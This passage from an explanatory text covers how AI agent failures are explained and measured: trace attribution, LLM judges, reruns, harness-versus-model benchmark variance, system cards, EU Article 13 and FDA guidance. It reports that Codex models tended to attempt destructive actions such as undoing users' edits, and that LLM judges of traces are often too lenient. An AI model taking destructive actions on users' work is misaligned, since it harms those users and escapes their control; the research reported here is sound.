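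That conclusion was certain before the experiment. The regression received six yes-or-no answers per run and nothing about steps, so no explanation of the regression could identify a step. A method given only "state consistency: violated" could never find the sentence about K41. The bridge applies both methods to the same runs but gives the trace to only one.

In a fairer test, researchers would plant a known mistake in each of a few dozen traces. Some developers would get an attribution showing which earlier passages in the trace most affected the harmful tool call, and others would get the judge's review. The researchers would then count how many in each group found the mistake. Attribution might do rather well, since for Leila it would point directly to step 4. Chaduvula and colleagues themselves accept that attribution for a single step can be informative if it comes with the options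 the agent had and the state it was working from.

### Finding out what a step caused

In their survey *From Models to Systems* (which shares its title with the textbook chapter about the toaster), Roth, Edwards and colleagues (2026) argue that explainable AI needs a different goal now that language models work with tools. They want system-level explanations to cover which tools a product used, how it used them, and how the steps recorded in the trace *causally* influenced its behavior. In *Transparency in Agentic AI*, Raza, Radwan and colleagues likewise find that methods for explaining single predictions serve agents poorly. Four of these five researchers also worked on the Chaduvula experiment, so their paper is not independent support for that experiment.

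A judge's flags can't establish what "causally" mattered, because a trace records the order of events but not which of them mattered. A simulated airline is well suited to testing this, because an engineer can reset the records, restore the conversation as it stood at step 4, replace "K41" with "M88" in the model's sentence and let the agent continue. This is the same idea as the workers' corrections to the captioning system, applied to one step of one run.

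Since the model's output varies, the engineer needs many reruns. If the agent cancels the right trip in 19 of 20 reruns with the corrected sentence, and in none of 20 with the original, then the original sentence explains the wrong cancellation. The engineer should also restart the agent 20 times from the end of step 3 without changing anything. If it confuses the bookings once, Leila was unlucky. If it does so twelve times, something about how the tool presents two bookings makes the mistake likely, and the airline should change that.

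### An account, its evidence and a check

Chaduvula and colleagues propose that every explanation should come as a *Minimal Explanation Packet* with three parts. For Leila, they could look like this:

- The account: the agent mixed up two booking numbers in step 4 and canceled the wrong trip in step 6.
- The evidence: her request, the two lookup results, the sentence in step 4 and the cancellation call.
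- The verification: the judge's flags, and reruns that show whether the account is right.

For the job-posting classifier, the account would be the words with the largest shares. The evidence would be the posting, its label and the model's confidence. The check would be whether the ranking of words stays the same when the text changes slightly.

The packet is a sensible idea because it lets a reader reject a bad account. In Leila's packet, a rerun is a much stronger check than a judge's flag, because a rerun can prove the account wrong and a flag is only another model's opinion of the trace. The researchers recommend both, but their reported results come from flags. Their list of evidence also omits the harness's version and settings, which were the explanation in the Claude Code case from the spring of 2026.

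### Recorded actions and stated reasons

Step 6 is a recorded action. The harness ran the tool and the airline's records changed, regardless of what the model wrote. "The Denver trip is K41", however, is the model's own statement. It may have led to the cancellation, or the model may have written it to match a choice it would have made anyway, for instance because K41 came first in the list. If an engineer reverses the list and the agent then picks M88, the order of the bookings influenced the choice, even though that influence appears nowhere in the trace.

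Chaduvula and colleagues warn that such reasons are self-reported and can differ from what caused the behavior. Megagon's *ACL 2026 Highlights* describes a related problem, "Tool-Induced Myopia", in which access to a tool such as a code interpreter makes a model's answers more accurate but its reasoning worse. A correct answer therefore doesn't guarantee that the reasoning written before it is sound.

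Vineis and colleagues deal with this by keeping the two kinds of evidence apart. Their software divides the user's goal into requirements and tracks three things about each one at every step:

- whether the agent acts as if it has met the requirement
- whether the agent's own text supports that
- whether anything returned by a tool supports it.

A language model proposes the entries and must cite the part of the trace that supports each one. Fixed rules remove entries without valid support, and another program turns the rest into a step-by-step report. A model then writes a short explanation from that report.

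Leila's case requires the agent to cancel the Denver trip. The agent acts as if it has done so, and its own text supports this, but no tool result does. Vineis and colleagues call this "self grounded" and group it with the cases where behavior matches the evidence. That seems too generous for an agent that can spend or refund money. The label is still useful because a supervisor could see from it that the only support for the cancellation came from the agent.

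To test the method, human annotators wrote their own reports on 32 traces from question-answering agents. On a strict measure of agreement with the human reports, from 0 to 1, the software's reports scored 0.82 and reports that a language model wrote in one go scored 0.06. Both kinds of report had to use the method's own elaborate format, which probably explains some of the gap.

When the researchers gave a model the trace and asked it to explain in plain language what had happened, human evaluation found 46% of the explanations unfaithful to the trace, though many of these still seemed reasonably complete. A language-model judge was far too lenient. It gave overall approval to 83% of the explanations written this way, while human evaluation approved 22%. Across all the methods in the study, it rejected only 11 of the 33 explanations that the humans had rejected. These samples come from just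 12 questions, and the researchers were testing their own method, but the results are a good reason to check any model that judges traces, including the one in the airline experiment, against the judgments of people who have read them.

### What a long trace leaves out

Vineis and colleagues stress that their method can explain only what the log contains. They used one public collection of traces that consists mostly of the agent's reasoning and doesn't explicitly show its calls to outside tools. Their reports were least accurate on that collection, scoring 0.64 compared with 0.84 and 0.90 for two agents they had built. The agents also differed in other ways, so the missing calls may not explain the lower score.

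A log of every event can also mislead, because it may show information the model no longer had. If the airline's harness had deleted the Denver lookup from the conversation before step 4, as Claude Code's harness did with old reasoning, the log would still show the lookup, and a reader would conclude that the model had ignored it. Storing the exact text the model received at each step would prevent this but make the trace even longer.

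Long traces are already a problem for software as well as for people. Vineis and colleagues gave a model up to 20 attempts to explain each of 548 traces directly, and it failed on 99 of them. Some traces exceeded the limit of the free service the researchers used, at more than 250,000 tokens with the instructions included, or roughly two novels' worth of text. A higher limit would let the model process the whole trace, but Leila's airline would still have to trust the summary or read the trace itself.

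### Who can read the logs

For *XAGEN*, Wang, Koh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 people at one multinational organization who worked with groups of cooperating agents. Seven were developers and two were experts in other fields with little knowledge of AI. All 12 described a steep learning curve with the existing tools. One participant complained that missing entries meant adding print statements to the code by hand. Another used ordinary code to process one agent's output before passing it to the next, and kept having to work out "whether the agent is wrong or our code logic is wrong". The machine-learning engineers of 2020 had the same trouble with single models.

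Wang and colleagues then built XAGEN, a debugging tool that turns the log into a flowchart of agents, tasks and tools. A language-model judge scores each finished task and explains the score. Users can click on any part of the chart, comment on the output, change the instructions and run everything again. The judge takes their comments into account the next time it scores.

Eight people from the organization tried XAGEN. They had to improve two deliberately flawed workflows, one that designed a web page and one that wrote a survey of related research. Each person used XAGEN for one workflow, and raw logs and AgentOps, a commercial monitoring tool, for the other. They rated XAGEN higher for understanding, usability, helpfulness and satisfaction, and liked its flowchart best. They rated the feature for giving feedback lowest, perhaps because each session lasted only 20 minutes.

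The test measured neither how long people took to find a fault nor whether their corrections worked, so it can't support the abstract's stronger claim that XAGEN helped people locate failures more easily. Wang and colleagues plan to measure both. Until they do, it is a concern that some participants copied the judge's reasons straight into the agents' instructions. One found its feedback "sometimes even more thorough than my own". Copying saves time if the judge is right, but if it is as lenient as the one in the later study by Vineis and colleagues, people will leave faults alone because the judge's scores look fine.

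Leila needs only to hear that the agent canceled the Chicago trip by mistake, that the Denver trip is still booked, and whether the airline can restore her seat. A supervisor deciding on compensation needs steps 2 to 6, and the developer needs the whole trace with the versions and settings.

### Supplying explanations inside a product

Giving each of these people the right explanation takes more software. *X-SYS* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general five-part design for it. At an airline, the parts could divide the work as follows.

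1. *Interface services* show Leila, the supervisor and the developer different views of the same run.
2. *Explanation services* produce the account, for example by comparing the agent's statements with the tool results.
3. *Model services* provide access to the exact version of the model that handled the request.
4. *Data services* store the traces and earlier explanations, together with the versions that produced them.
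5. *Orchestration and governance* passes requests between the other parts, controls who may see what, and logs who asked for which explanation.

The separation lets a company replace one part without rebuilding the rest. The company can also prepare explanations that are slow to generate in advance, which matters because people lose their train of thought if a system takes longer than about a second to respond. Stored versions would let an investigator reconstruct an explanation months later, even if the airline has since changed its model.

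Labarta and colleagues demonstrate the design with SemanticLens, a tool for inspecting models that work with images. In one example, a skin-cancer model misclassifies a melanoma because someone has added the word "regular" to the picture. The user finds the internal component that responds to text and turns it off, and the model then gives the right diagnosis. This is an impressive way to test a cause, but it involves only one model. For the airline, the explanation services would also have to cover the tools, the harness and the booking records, and the design doesn't specify how.

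The researchers acknowledge that they have built only one such system and have not tested whether the design helps developers. The design also adds a good deal of software that can go wrong. If the data service stored Leila's trace under the wrong version, the developer would rerun step 4 with a different model, see it choose M88 every time, and close the complaint as impossible to reproduce.

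## The same model measured in different harnesses

A developer who wants to reproduce a complaint needs the right harness as well as the right model, and harnesses change much faster. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that five open-source coding agents each had between 1.5 and 18 releases a week, compared with 0.8 for Microsoft's code editor VS Code. When an agent gets worse after an update, users usually blame the model, although the Claude Code decline came from changes outside the model. The researchers therefore kept one model fixed and varied only the harness.

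### One model in 35 releases

The researchers installed 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent, from 0.0.10 to 0.10.3. Every release used the same copy of an open model, Qwen3-Next-80B, which they ran on their own server so that nobody could update it midway. Each release had two attempts at each of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in Python projects, with ten minutes per attempt. A fix counted only if the repaired program passed all its tests.

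The releases solved 30.5% of the tasks on average. The rate ranged from 23% to 39% with no clear trend, and one of the earliest releases reached 39%. Token use rose from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to nearly 668,000 in the latest. The text at the start of each conversation, mostly instructions and tool descriptions, grew by 8%, and newer releases called the model 18% more often, resending the whole conversation each time.

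The researchers linked some of the shifts to code changes.

| Releases | Main code changes | Tasks solved | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1.4 to 0.1.5 | rewritten search tools, new format for tool results | 26% to 26% | 217,000 to 330,000 |
| 0.2.3 to 0.3.0 | restructured input and output, support for more languages | 26% to 33% | 259,000 to 600,000 |
| 0.5.0 to 0.5.1 | new defaults for how the model picks words, reformatted tool descriptions | 27% to 34% | 561,000 to 642,000 |

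All these changes passed the project's 300-plus automated tests. The tests check that the software runs correctly, but they don't measure how many coding tasks the agent solves or how many tokens it uses.

The overall rise in token use is convincing because it is large and appeared in both sets of attempts. The links to particular code changes are informed guesses, since each release combined several changes and nobody tested them separately.

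The jumps in success rate are even less reliable. The two attempts agreed on 87.7% of tasks, and the researchers conclude that randomness in the model does not explain the differences between releases. But disagreement on the other 12.3% gives each release's score a standard deviation (the typical size of a chance error) of about 2.5 points, and the difference between two releases has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. In 34 steps from one release to the next, chance alone should produce one or two changes of 7 points or more. The result for release 0.5.0 is also doubtful because the paper elsewhere gives its success rate as 32.5%, which would shrink the gain in the last row to 1.5 points. Some releases probably were better than others, since the full spread of 16 points is wider than the 10 or so that chance would typically produce.

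The paper also ranks parts of a harness by how risky they are to change, with the code that communicates with the model among the riskiest. It would be a mistake for me or a development team to rely on this ranking, because the analysis covers ten components, nine measures of change and three outcomes, or up to 270 correlations. About 13 of them should look significant by chance, and the main results table contains five.

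### Dividing the credit for a score

An experiment with one model can't show whether the same harnesses would affect another model in the same way. To test that, researchers have to run at least two models in each of at least two harnesses. The smallest such experiment has four combinations, shown here with made-up scores.

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 50 | 55 |
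| Model B | 50 | 55 | 52.5 |
| Average | 55 | 52.5 | 53.75 |

The usual way to divide the variation among these scores uses squared differences, so that differences above and below the average don't cancel out.

1. *Model.* A's average is 1.25 points above the overall average, and B's is 1.25 below. Squaring 1.25 and counting it once for each of the four scores gives 4 × 1.25² = 6.25.
2. *Harness.* The averages of the two harnesses differ from the overall average by the same amounts, which gives another 6.25.
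3. *Interaction.* If the two effects simply added up, model A in harness 1 would score 53.75 + 1.25 + 1.25 = 56.25. It actually scores 60, which is 3.75 more. The other three scores also miss their predictions by 3.75 points in one direction or the other, so the interaction is 4 × 3.75² = 56.25.

The three parts add up to 68.75, the total variation of the four scores around their average. The model and the harness each account for 9% of it, and their interaction accounts for 82%.

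With an interaction this large, which model is better depends on the harness. A leads by 10 points in harness 1, and B leads by 5 in harness 2. Averaging the two gives A a 2.5-point lead, which doesn't match the result in either harness.

The interaction also lets people draw opposite conclusions from the same four numbers. They can attribute 91% of the variation (62.5 of 68.75) to the harness if they count the interaction as part of the harness effect, or 91% to the model if they count it as part of the model effect. Both sums are correct, but the interaction comes from the pairing of model and harness, so researchers should report it separately.

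### Five models and five harnesses on medical tasks

In *MedicalHarness* (October 2026), Wang, Zhao and Ding made this calculation with real agents. They ran five open models, including Qwen3.6-35B and GPT-OSS-120B, in five harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex. Each model attempted all 107 tasks three times in each harness, for a total of 8,025 runs. The repeated runs add a fourth part to the division, the variation between runs with the same model, harness and task.

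| Type of task | Model | Harness | Interaction | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating risk scores from a patient's record | 73% | 5% | 10% | 12% |
| Finding a fact in a long patient history | 47% | 25% | 14% | 13% |
| Processing clinical data, such as screening patients for trials | 36% | 10% | 14% | 40% |
| Working in a browser, such as resolving an insurance denial | 73% | 10% | 9% | 8% |
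| Average | 58% | 12% | 12% | 18% |

On average, the harness accounts for 12% of the variation by itself and 24% with the interaction, compared with 58% and 69% for the model. The model's share is therefore larger under either rule, unlike in the made-up table. The gap is smaller for long patient histories, where the harness's share rises to 40% with the interaction.

Part of the interaction is chance, because an average of three runs still contains some random variation, which the calculation includes in the interaction. By the standard formula, chance would contribute about 13 of the 14 percentage points for clinical data processing, where agents rarely succeeded. For the other three types it would contribute about 4 points or fewer, so those interactions are more believable.

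Much of the difference in scores between harnesses came from whether the agent delivered an answer. On the first two types of task, the share of runs that ended with an answer differed between harnesses by up to 54 percentage points for the same model. On questions that the agent answered in every harness, average scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. A low score could lead a hospital to replace a model that could answer the questions but often ran out of time or failed to submit its answers.

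To find out what causes an interaction, the researchers built a simple harness with features they could switch off one at a time. When they switched off the feature that kept a written plan in the model's context, GPT-OSS-120B's success rate on browser tasks fell by 18 percentage points, and its typical run shrank from 176.5 exchanges to 63. Qwen3.6-35B's success rate did not change. A developer who tested the plan on only one of these models would have reached the wrong conclusion about the other.

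Another test hid the tools behind a search function, a common way to shorten the instructions. The models found the tools but called them directly by name, which the harness rejected. On the risk-score tasks, Qwen3.6-35B used three times as many tokens to get the same score.

### Why published comparisons disagree

In the position paper *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (May 2026) argue that the harness often matters more than the model when leading models work on long tasks. They cite Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on a coding benchmark in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. That 9.5-point difference is larger than the gains of 2 to 4 points that papers often present as meaningful progress in models. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion from 54 benchmarks in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*. In *Agent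 Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (October 2026) found that how much the harness matters varies greatly between benchmarks.

| | Models | Harnesses | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues | 3 of similar ability | 3, from minimal to elaborate | variance of scores | harness 7.8 times model |
| Shi and colleagues | 8, from small to leading | 4 finished products, 2 per model | range of average effects | model 5.2 times harness |
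| Hardy and colleagues | 54 on the main leaderboard | 2 or 3 per benchmark there | agreement between harnesses on the ranking of models | 0.151 to 0.852 |

Much of the disagreement between the first two comes from their choice of models. Zhang, Xu and colleagues picked GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 because they were close together on a coding leaderboard, which left little room for differences between the models to affect the results. Shi and colleagues included GPT-5 nano, a small, cheap model, alongside Claude Opus 4.6.

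The two studies also compared different kinds of harness. The weakest one in the May experiment had no retries after a failed tool call, no checks on the model's work and no way to shorten a long conversation. The strongest had all of these. Moving from the weakest to the strongest raised scores by 8.5 to 13 points. Shi and colleagues compared harnesses that people already use, and whose designers had presumably fixed the worst problems. They ran each model in a shared harness, Terminus-2, and in its own maker's product, so they could not measure how well a model works in another maker's product, such as a GPT model in Claude Code.

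The two ratios also measure spread differently. The 7.8 is a ratio of variances, which are squared quantities, so it corresponds to a spread about 2.8 times as wide. Shi and colleagues compared ordinary ranges, which were 0.451 for models and 0.087 for harnesses on a scale from 0 to 1.

For the May result, dividing the variation among the nine published averages as in the example gives the harness 88%, the model 3%, and interaction and chance together 9%. The harness's large share therefore does not come from assigning the interaction to one side. The experiment shows that a harness *can* matter far more than the choice among similar models, and the researchers claim no more than that. Their count of six ranking reversals in nine possible comparisons is less secure, because two of the six depend on Kimi K2.6's half-point lead over GPT-5.4 in one harness, which amounts to one solved task in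 200 runs.

### Changing the sample in Harness-Bench

In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 office and software tasks, once per combination. These are enough combinations to show how much the results depend on which models and harnesses are included. The table divides the variation in their published averages, first for all entries and then without the weakest ones.

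| Included | Model | Harness | Interaction and chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten models and seven harnesses | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| Without the two weakest models (Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B) | 31% | 28% | 41% |
| Also without the weakest harness (Nanobot) | 44% | 5% | 51% |

Removing two models makes the harness look almost as important as the model, but removing one harness as well makes the harness look nearly irrelevant. So no single percentage can measure how much harnesses matter in general. A useful figure has to come from the models and harnesses someone is choosing between.

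The last column mixes interaction with chance because each combination ran only once. To test whether the interaction was useful, Yao and colleagues chose the best harness for each model on some of the tasks, then tried those choices on the rest. Compared with using one harness for every model, this changed the average score, which includes partial credit, by no more than 0.14 points in either direction. It raised the share of tasks completed in full by about 2.6 percentage points. Matching the harness to the model thus seems to help agents complete tasks.

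### Why more tasks may not settle a ranking

The figures from Hardy and colleagues estimate how closely two harnesses would agree on the ranking of the same models. A value near 1 means that changing the harness barely alters the ranking, and a value near 0 means that the two rankings have little in common. A harness can have a large effect on scores without changing the ranking, for example by adding 10 points to every model's score.

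A natural response to an unreliable ranking is to add tasks. A simplified version of the researchers' formula shows why this may not help:

reliability = M ÷ (M + I/h + R/(t × h))

M is the variation between models, I is the variation from the interaction between models and harnesses, and R is the remaining variation in single runs. The test uses t tasks and h harnesses. With M = 6, I = 4 and R = 50, a test of 50 tasks in one harness has a reliability of 0.55. Using 200 tasks raises it only to 0.59, and no number of tasks can raise it above 0.60, because adding tasks does not reduce I. Running 50 tasks in four harnesses also takes 200 runs per model but raises the reliability to 0.83.

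In the real data, adding any number of similar tasks would improve the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.097. This estimate is uncertain because each benchmark has only two or three harnesses, which provide little evidence of how much harnesses vary. The researchers also count one model at two levels of reasoning effort as two models. In a product like Claude Code, the harness sets the default effort, so a harness change could cause some of what they count as model differences.

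### A harness effect that could be chance

Small tests can show large harness effects by chance. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 15 customer-service tasks from TAU-bench, the benchmark that also supplied the simulated airline. Each model ran once on each task in each of the four harnesses that come with the benchmark. Changing the harness moved one model's success rate by as much as 0.267, or four of the 15 tasks. It also changed the ranking. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one harness and came last in another.

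If an agent always solved five of the 15 tasks and had an even chance of solving each of the other ten, its best and worst results over four identical runs would differ by four tasks or more about 39% of the time. With three such agents, the chance of at least one gap that large would be about 78%. Random variation between runs could therefore produce an effect much like the published one, even if the harness made no difference.

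Zhang, Motaali and colleagues found that the harness accounted for 2.9% of the variation and the model for 0.8%, which they take to mean that the harness mattered more on these tasks. However, they also say that none of the differences was statistically significant and that the noise in single runs was about as large as the differences. With so little data, a second run could reverse the order.

Repeating the imaginary agent's test 25 times in each harness would reduce the standard deviation of the difference between two harnesses from about 15 percentage points to 3. But the repeats would establish the difference only for those 15 tasks, so researchers who want to generalize to other customers also need more tasks.

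### Reporting on a model or on a product

To find out which model is better, researchers should run every model on the same tasks in the same harness, with the same limits on time and steps. To separate the effects of the model and the harness, Zhang, Xu and colleagues recommend testing at least two models and two clearly different harnesses. The report should give the score of every combination, the variation between repeated runs, and any change in the models' ranking. An average alone would hide a reversal like the one between models A and B. If the test used only one harness, its conclusion should name that harness and its version.

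The report should also state which decisions the harness makes, because a capable harness can hide the differences between models. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues examined a data-collection benchmark whose harness automatically retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result. On one task, seven models submitted identical data and got perfect scores. When the models had to do those steps themselves, four still scored 1.0, GPT-4o scored 0.4 and the other two scored 0. The first test measured the product fairly but provided almost no information about the models.

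Tests of a deployed product should keep the model and harness together. Testers should use the release that customers get, with its default settings, and record both versions. If the product is a tool for clinicians, a trial of the workflow has to follow. Customers get the benefit or harm of that particular pairing, so the test should include the interaction between model and harness. Complete products can also be ranked more reliably. Hardy and colleagues put the reliability of such rankings between 0.935 and 0.994, compared with 0.148 to 0.841 for rankings of the models inside them.

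Besides a success rate, a product report should include how often the agent gives no answer, how often it finishes the whole job, and what each task costs. In Harness-Bench, OpenCode had the highest average score, 66.3, and cost about 24 cents per task. OpenClaw scored 65.5 but completed slightly more tasks in full and cost about 15 cents per task, so many buyers would reasonably prefer it.

Developers should repeat these measurements after updates, but they can't measure everything on every release. At the level of noise in the Qwen Code study, it would take about 550 runs of each version for a 3-percentage-point drop in the success rate to be even twice its standard deviation. A jump in token use like the one in release 0.1.5 should show up in far fewer runs. A team that releases software every day could check token use and missing answers each time, and save the larger success-rate test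 for major changes.

With these made-up scores, the answer depends on who is asking. A company committed to harness 2 should choose model B, which scores 55 there against A's 50. A company that can choose both the model and the harness should take model A in harness 1, which scores 60. A researcher who wants to know which model is better should report that A leads by 10 points in harness 1 and B leads by 5 in harness 2.

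## What system cards, instructions for use and published prompts explain

A company that chooses model A in harness 1 still has to tell its customers what they are using. It could publish a *system card*, which describes a product's parts and how they work together. It could write instructions for use, which EU law will soon require for some AI systems. Or it could publish its system prompt, as Elon Musk's company xAI did after its chatbot Grok began bringing up South African politics in unrelated conversations. These documents differ a good deal in what readers can learn from them and do with that information.

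### Meta's cards for Instagram

In February 2022, Meta published a prototype system card for Instagram's feed. The card covered the software that ranks unseen posts from the accounts a person follows by how likely that person is to be interested in them. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) explains why the company wanted more than *model cards*, the standard documents that each describe one trained model. Several models and some ordinary software work together to rank a feed, and one model can do different jobs. A model that recognizes what is in a photo might help remove harmful posts in one product and recommend posts in another, but its model card would be the same for both.

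*System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, by Procope, Cheema and colleagues, describes a system card that opens with the product's purpose, its version and a diagram of its components. Readers can click through to the model card for each model, or to a summary of how well other parts, such as human review, perform. The card can also follow an example input through every step and let readers change the input to see how the result changes. Being able to change the input is the most valuable feature, because readers can test a guess about the product instead of relying on the company's description.

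Suppose Noor wonders why her sister's posts rarely reach the top of her feed. She could learn from the card that the ranking depends partly on her history and settings, so she might react to those posts more often or change a setting. But she couldn't learn why yesterday's post ranked fortieth, because the card describes how the software works in general, and Meta may be testing a different version on her account. Meta acknowledges that its constant experiments make a card more relevant to some readers than to others.

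By mid-2023 Meta had 22 system cards, 14 of them for Facebook. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta also planned to expand "Why am I seeing this?", a feature that explains individual recommendations and so comes closer to answering Noor's question. Meta says it added a section on customizing what users see in response to their feedback.

Keeping the cards current is harder. In 2022 Meta suggested time stamps so that readers would know a card's age. In April 2026, Meta's *Our approach to explaining ranking*, the page that links to the cards, still showed an update date of December 31, 2023. Individual cards may have been newer, but a reader who saw that date had good reason to wonder whether they were out of date.

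### A laboratory's card for a coding agent

AI laboratories also publish system cards, though many are mostly about a model. Some products had no card. *AI System Disclosures*, from the US government agency NTIA, noted that Google had released a card for its PaLM 2 model but none for Bard, the chatbot that ran on it.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) covers GPT-5.2-Codex, a model for the company's coding agent, and separates the safeguards in the product from those trained into the model.

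- *In the product.* Codex runs commands in a sandbox, an isolated area of the computer. By default it has no network access and can edit only the current project. Users can approve commands outside the sandbox or open the network to sites they choose.
- *In the model.* OpenAI trained the model to refuse help with cyberattacks and to leave users' work alone. Codex models had been more likely to try something destructive when they came across edits the user had made in the meantime. So OpenAI simulated a user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for not undoing them.

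The sandbox blocks an edit outside the project regardless of what the model writes, whereas training only makes a bad edit less likely. If Ines switched to Codex and gave it full access to her computer, the training would still apply but the sandbox would not. She could work this out from the card, which also advises users to review the output carefully and allow only trusted sites. The part about destructive actions doesn't suggest saving a copy of your work first, which would have been the obvious next step.

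Much of the rest is for other readers. OpenAI reports how the model handled forbidden requests in chat, but says it doesn't think these tests reflect the real risks of a coding model. It also attributes a record score on hacking challenges partly to *compaction*, which lets the model continue after a conversation exceeds its length limit. OpenAI describes the harness in that test only briefly, as one that lets the model call tools and run commands, so readers can't tell whether the score would carry over to another product. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports*, a newsletter article, warns that mixing these kinds of document lets people use evidence about one thing to support claims about another. OpenAI mostly avoids this by stating the limits of its chat tests.

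The card also came out on December 18, 2025, during the slowdown that Fitch later traced to a security measure in Codex. The product safeguards it describes include the sandbox and network restrictions but not that measure, so the card would not have helped a developer work out why their calculations had become ten times slower.

This is one card from a year ago, so it can't show what every laboratory publishes now. A card can also cover a whole product, not just a model. Red Hat, a business software company, has published one for its "Ask Red Hat" chatbot.

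### What Article 13 requires

Meta and OpenAI chose what to put in their cards. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires a minimum of information about high-risk AI systems. The provider, which is the company that develops the system or has it developed and puts it on the market, must give the deployer instructions for use.

Suppose Dana's bank buys its scoring model from a software company. The left column paraphrases the main items in the European Commission's *Article 13*, and the right column gives one way the bank could use each.

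| The instructions must cover | What the bank could do |
|---|---|
| intended purpose | avoid using a model for personal loans on mortgages |
| expected accuracy, and known circumstances that affect it | compare its own default rates with the vendor's |
| foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights | decide which refusals need a second look |
| performance for particular groups, when appropriate | send applicants the model handles badly to a loan officer |
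| specifications for input data, when appropriate | find out what a blank field does to the score |
| how to interpret the output and use it appropriately, where applicable | learn whether 24% means default within a year or at any time |
| changes the provider planned in advance | recheck the 20% cutoff after each one |
| measures for human oversight | train officers to overrule the score |
| maintenance, and where relevant how to collect and read the logs | reconstruct Dana's refusal later |

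This is much closer to guidance for use than a feature attribution is. The words "where applicable" qualify the row on interpreting the output, but the article's first paragraph separately requires the AI system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately.

The instructions go to the bank, and Article 13 gives Dana no right to see them. Her right to an explanation comes from Article 86 or the GDPR. The vendor also can't describe what the bank adds, such as its cutoff, its fraud rule or how often its officers overturn a refusal.

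A provider could also follow the list and still leave the user uninformed. The article requires the provider to state the system's level of accuracy and its metrics. A vendor of a sepsis model could arguably meet that requirement by reporting an AUC of 0.82, which wouldn't help a nurse decide what to do about an alert. The article also requires information to be "relevant, accessible and comprehensible", and the nurse will get something more useful only if the vendor and the authorities take those words seriously.

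### When Article 13 applies

No provider has to comply with Article 13 of the EU's AI Act yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 and moved the compliance dates.

| High-risk AI system | Article 13 applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as credit assessment and employment | December 2, 2027 |
| Products under EU safety law listed in Annex I, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

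The earlier date for the Annex III uses was August 2, 2026, according to the National Law Review. The amending law attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities.

AI systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply are covered only if their design later changes significantly. Dana's bank could buy a scoring model in November 2027 and use it for years without the vendor ever owing it these instructions. (AI systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.) It isn't obvious how this rule treats changes to the wrapper. A new system prompt can change a product's behavior more than retraining the model does, but somebody will have to decide whether it is a significant change in design.

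The European Commission can also limit Article 13 for medical devices and some other products where sector law already gives equal or better protection. It has until August 2, 2027 to specify those cases.

According to the European Commission, a narrower duty under Article 50 has applied since August 2, 2026. Providers must make sure people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system. Dana would learn from this that the bank's chatbot is a machine, but not why it refused her.

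### Can a clinician check the reasons?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses explanation to help decide which software it regulates. Under US law, software that advises clinicians is not a medical device if it meets four criteria. The fourth requires the software to be intended to let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these criteria, but it is guidance, so companies may meet the fourth in other ways.

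To satisfy it, the FDA recommends four kinds of information:

1. the purpose, the intended users and the intended patients
2. the inputs, how to obtain them and how good they have to be
3. a plain-language account of how the developer built and tested the software, including the data and the results
4. details about the particular patient, including any missing or unexpected inputs.

The last item goes beyond what Article 13 expressly lists, because it puts the explanation in the output. One of the FDA's examples is software that suggests treatments for kidney failure from medical guidelines. The software shows how the patient matches the guidelines' criteria and whether any expected information was missing from the record. A warning like that would have helped users of Epic's revised sepsis score when a blood count was missing. The FDA also asks developers to put the information most relevant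 to the decision first and avoid overloading the reader.

An explanation doesn't help a user who has no time to read it, so the FDA considers that software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion however well the developer documents it. In one of its examples, software predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA does not intend to regulate that software as a device, but it would if the software predicted a problem in the next 24 hours. A sepsis alert would probably be regulated too. This division is sensible because disclosure can partly replace regulation when a clinician is able to check the advice. Otherwise, someone has to test the product beforehand.

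Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA moved the exclusion of time-critical uses from the third criterion to the fourth without defining "time critical". A warning about the next three days might or might not count as time-critical.

A deeper weakness is that the criterion depends on what the developer intends the clinician to be able to do. The FDA recognizes that people over-rely on automated advice and says developers may "in some cases" need to test usability. In Jabbour's experiment, accurate heatmaps did little to protect clinicians from a biased model, which suggests that developers should test usability more often.

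The FDA is now considering generative AI, software that produces new text or images. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes an agency discussion paper that sorts these devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be. The Chamber, a business lobby, supports that approach but wants it refined. Hundreds of other comments came in, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

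### Grok's published prompt

Publishing a system prompt seems more direct than describing the product. xAI tried this in 2025.

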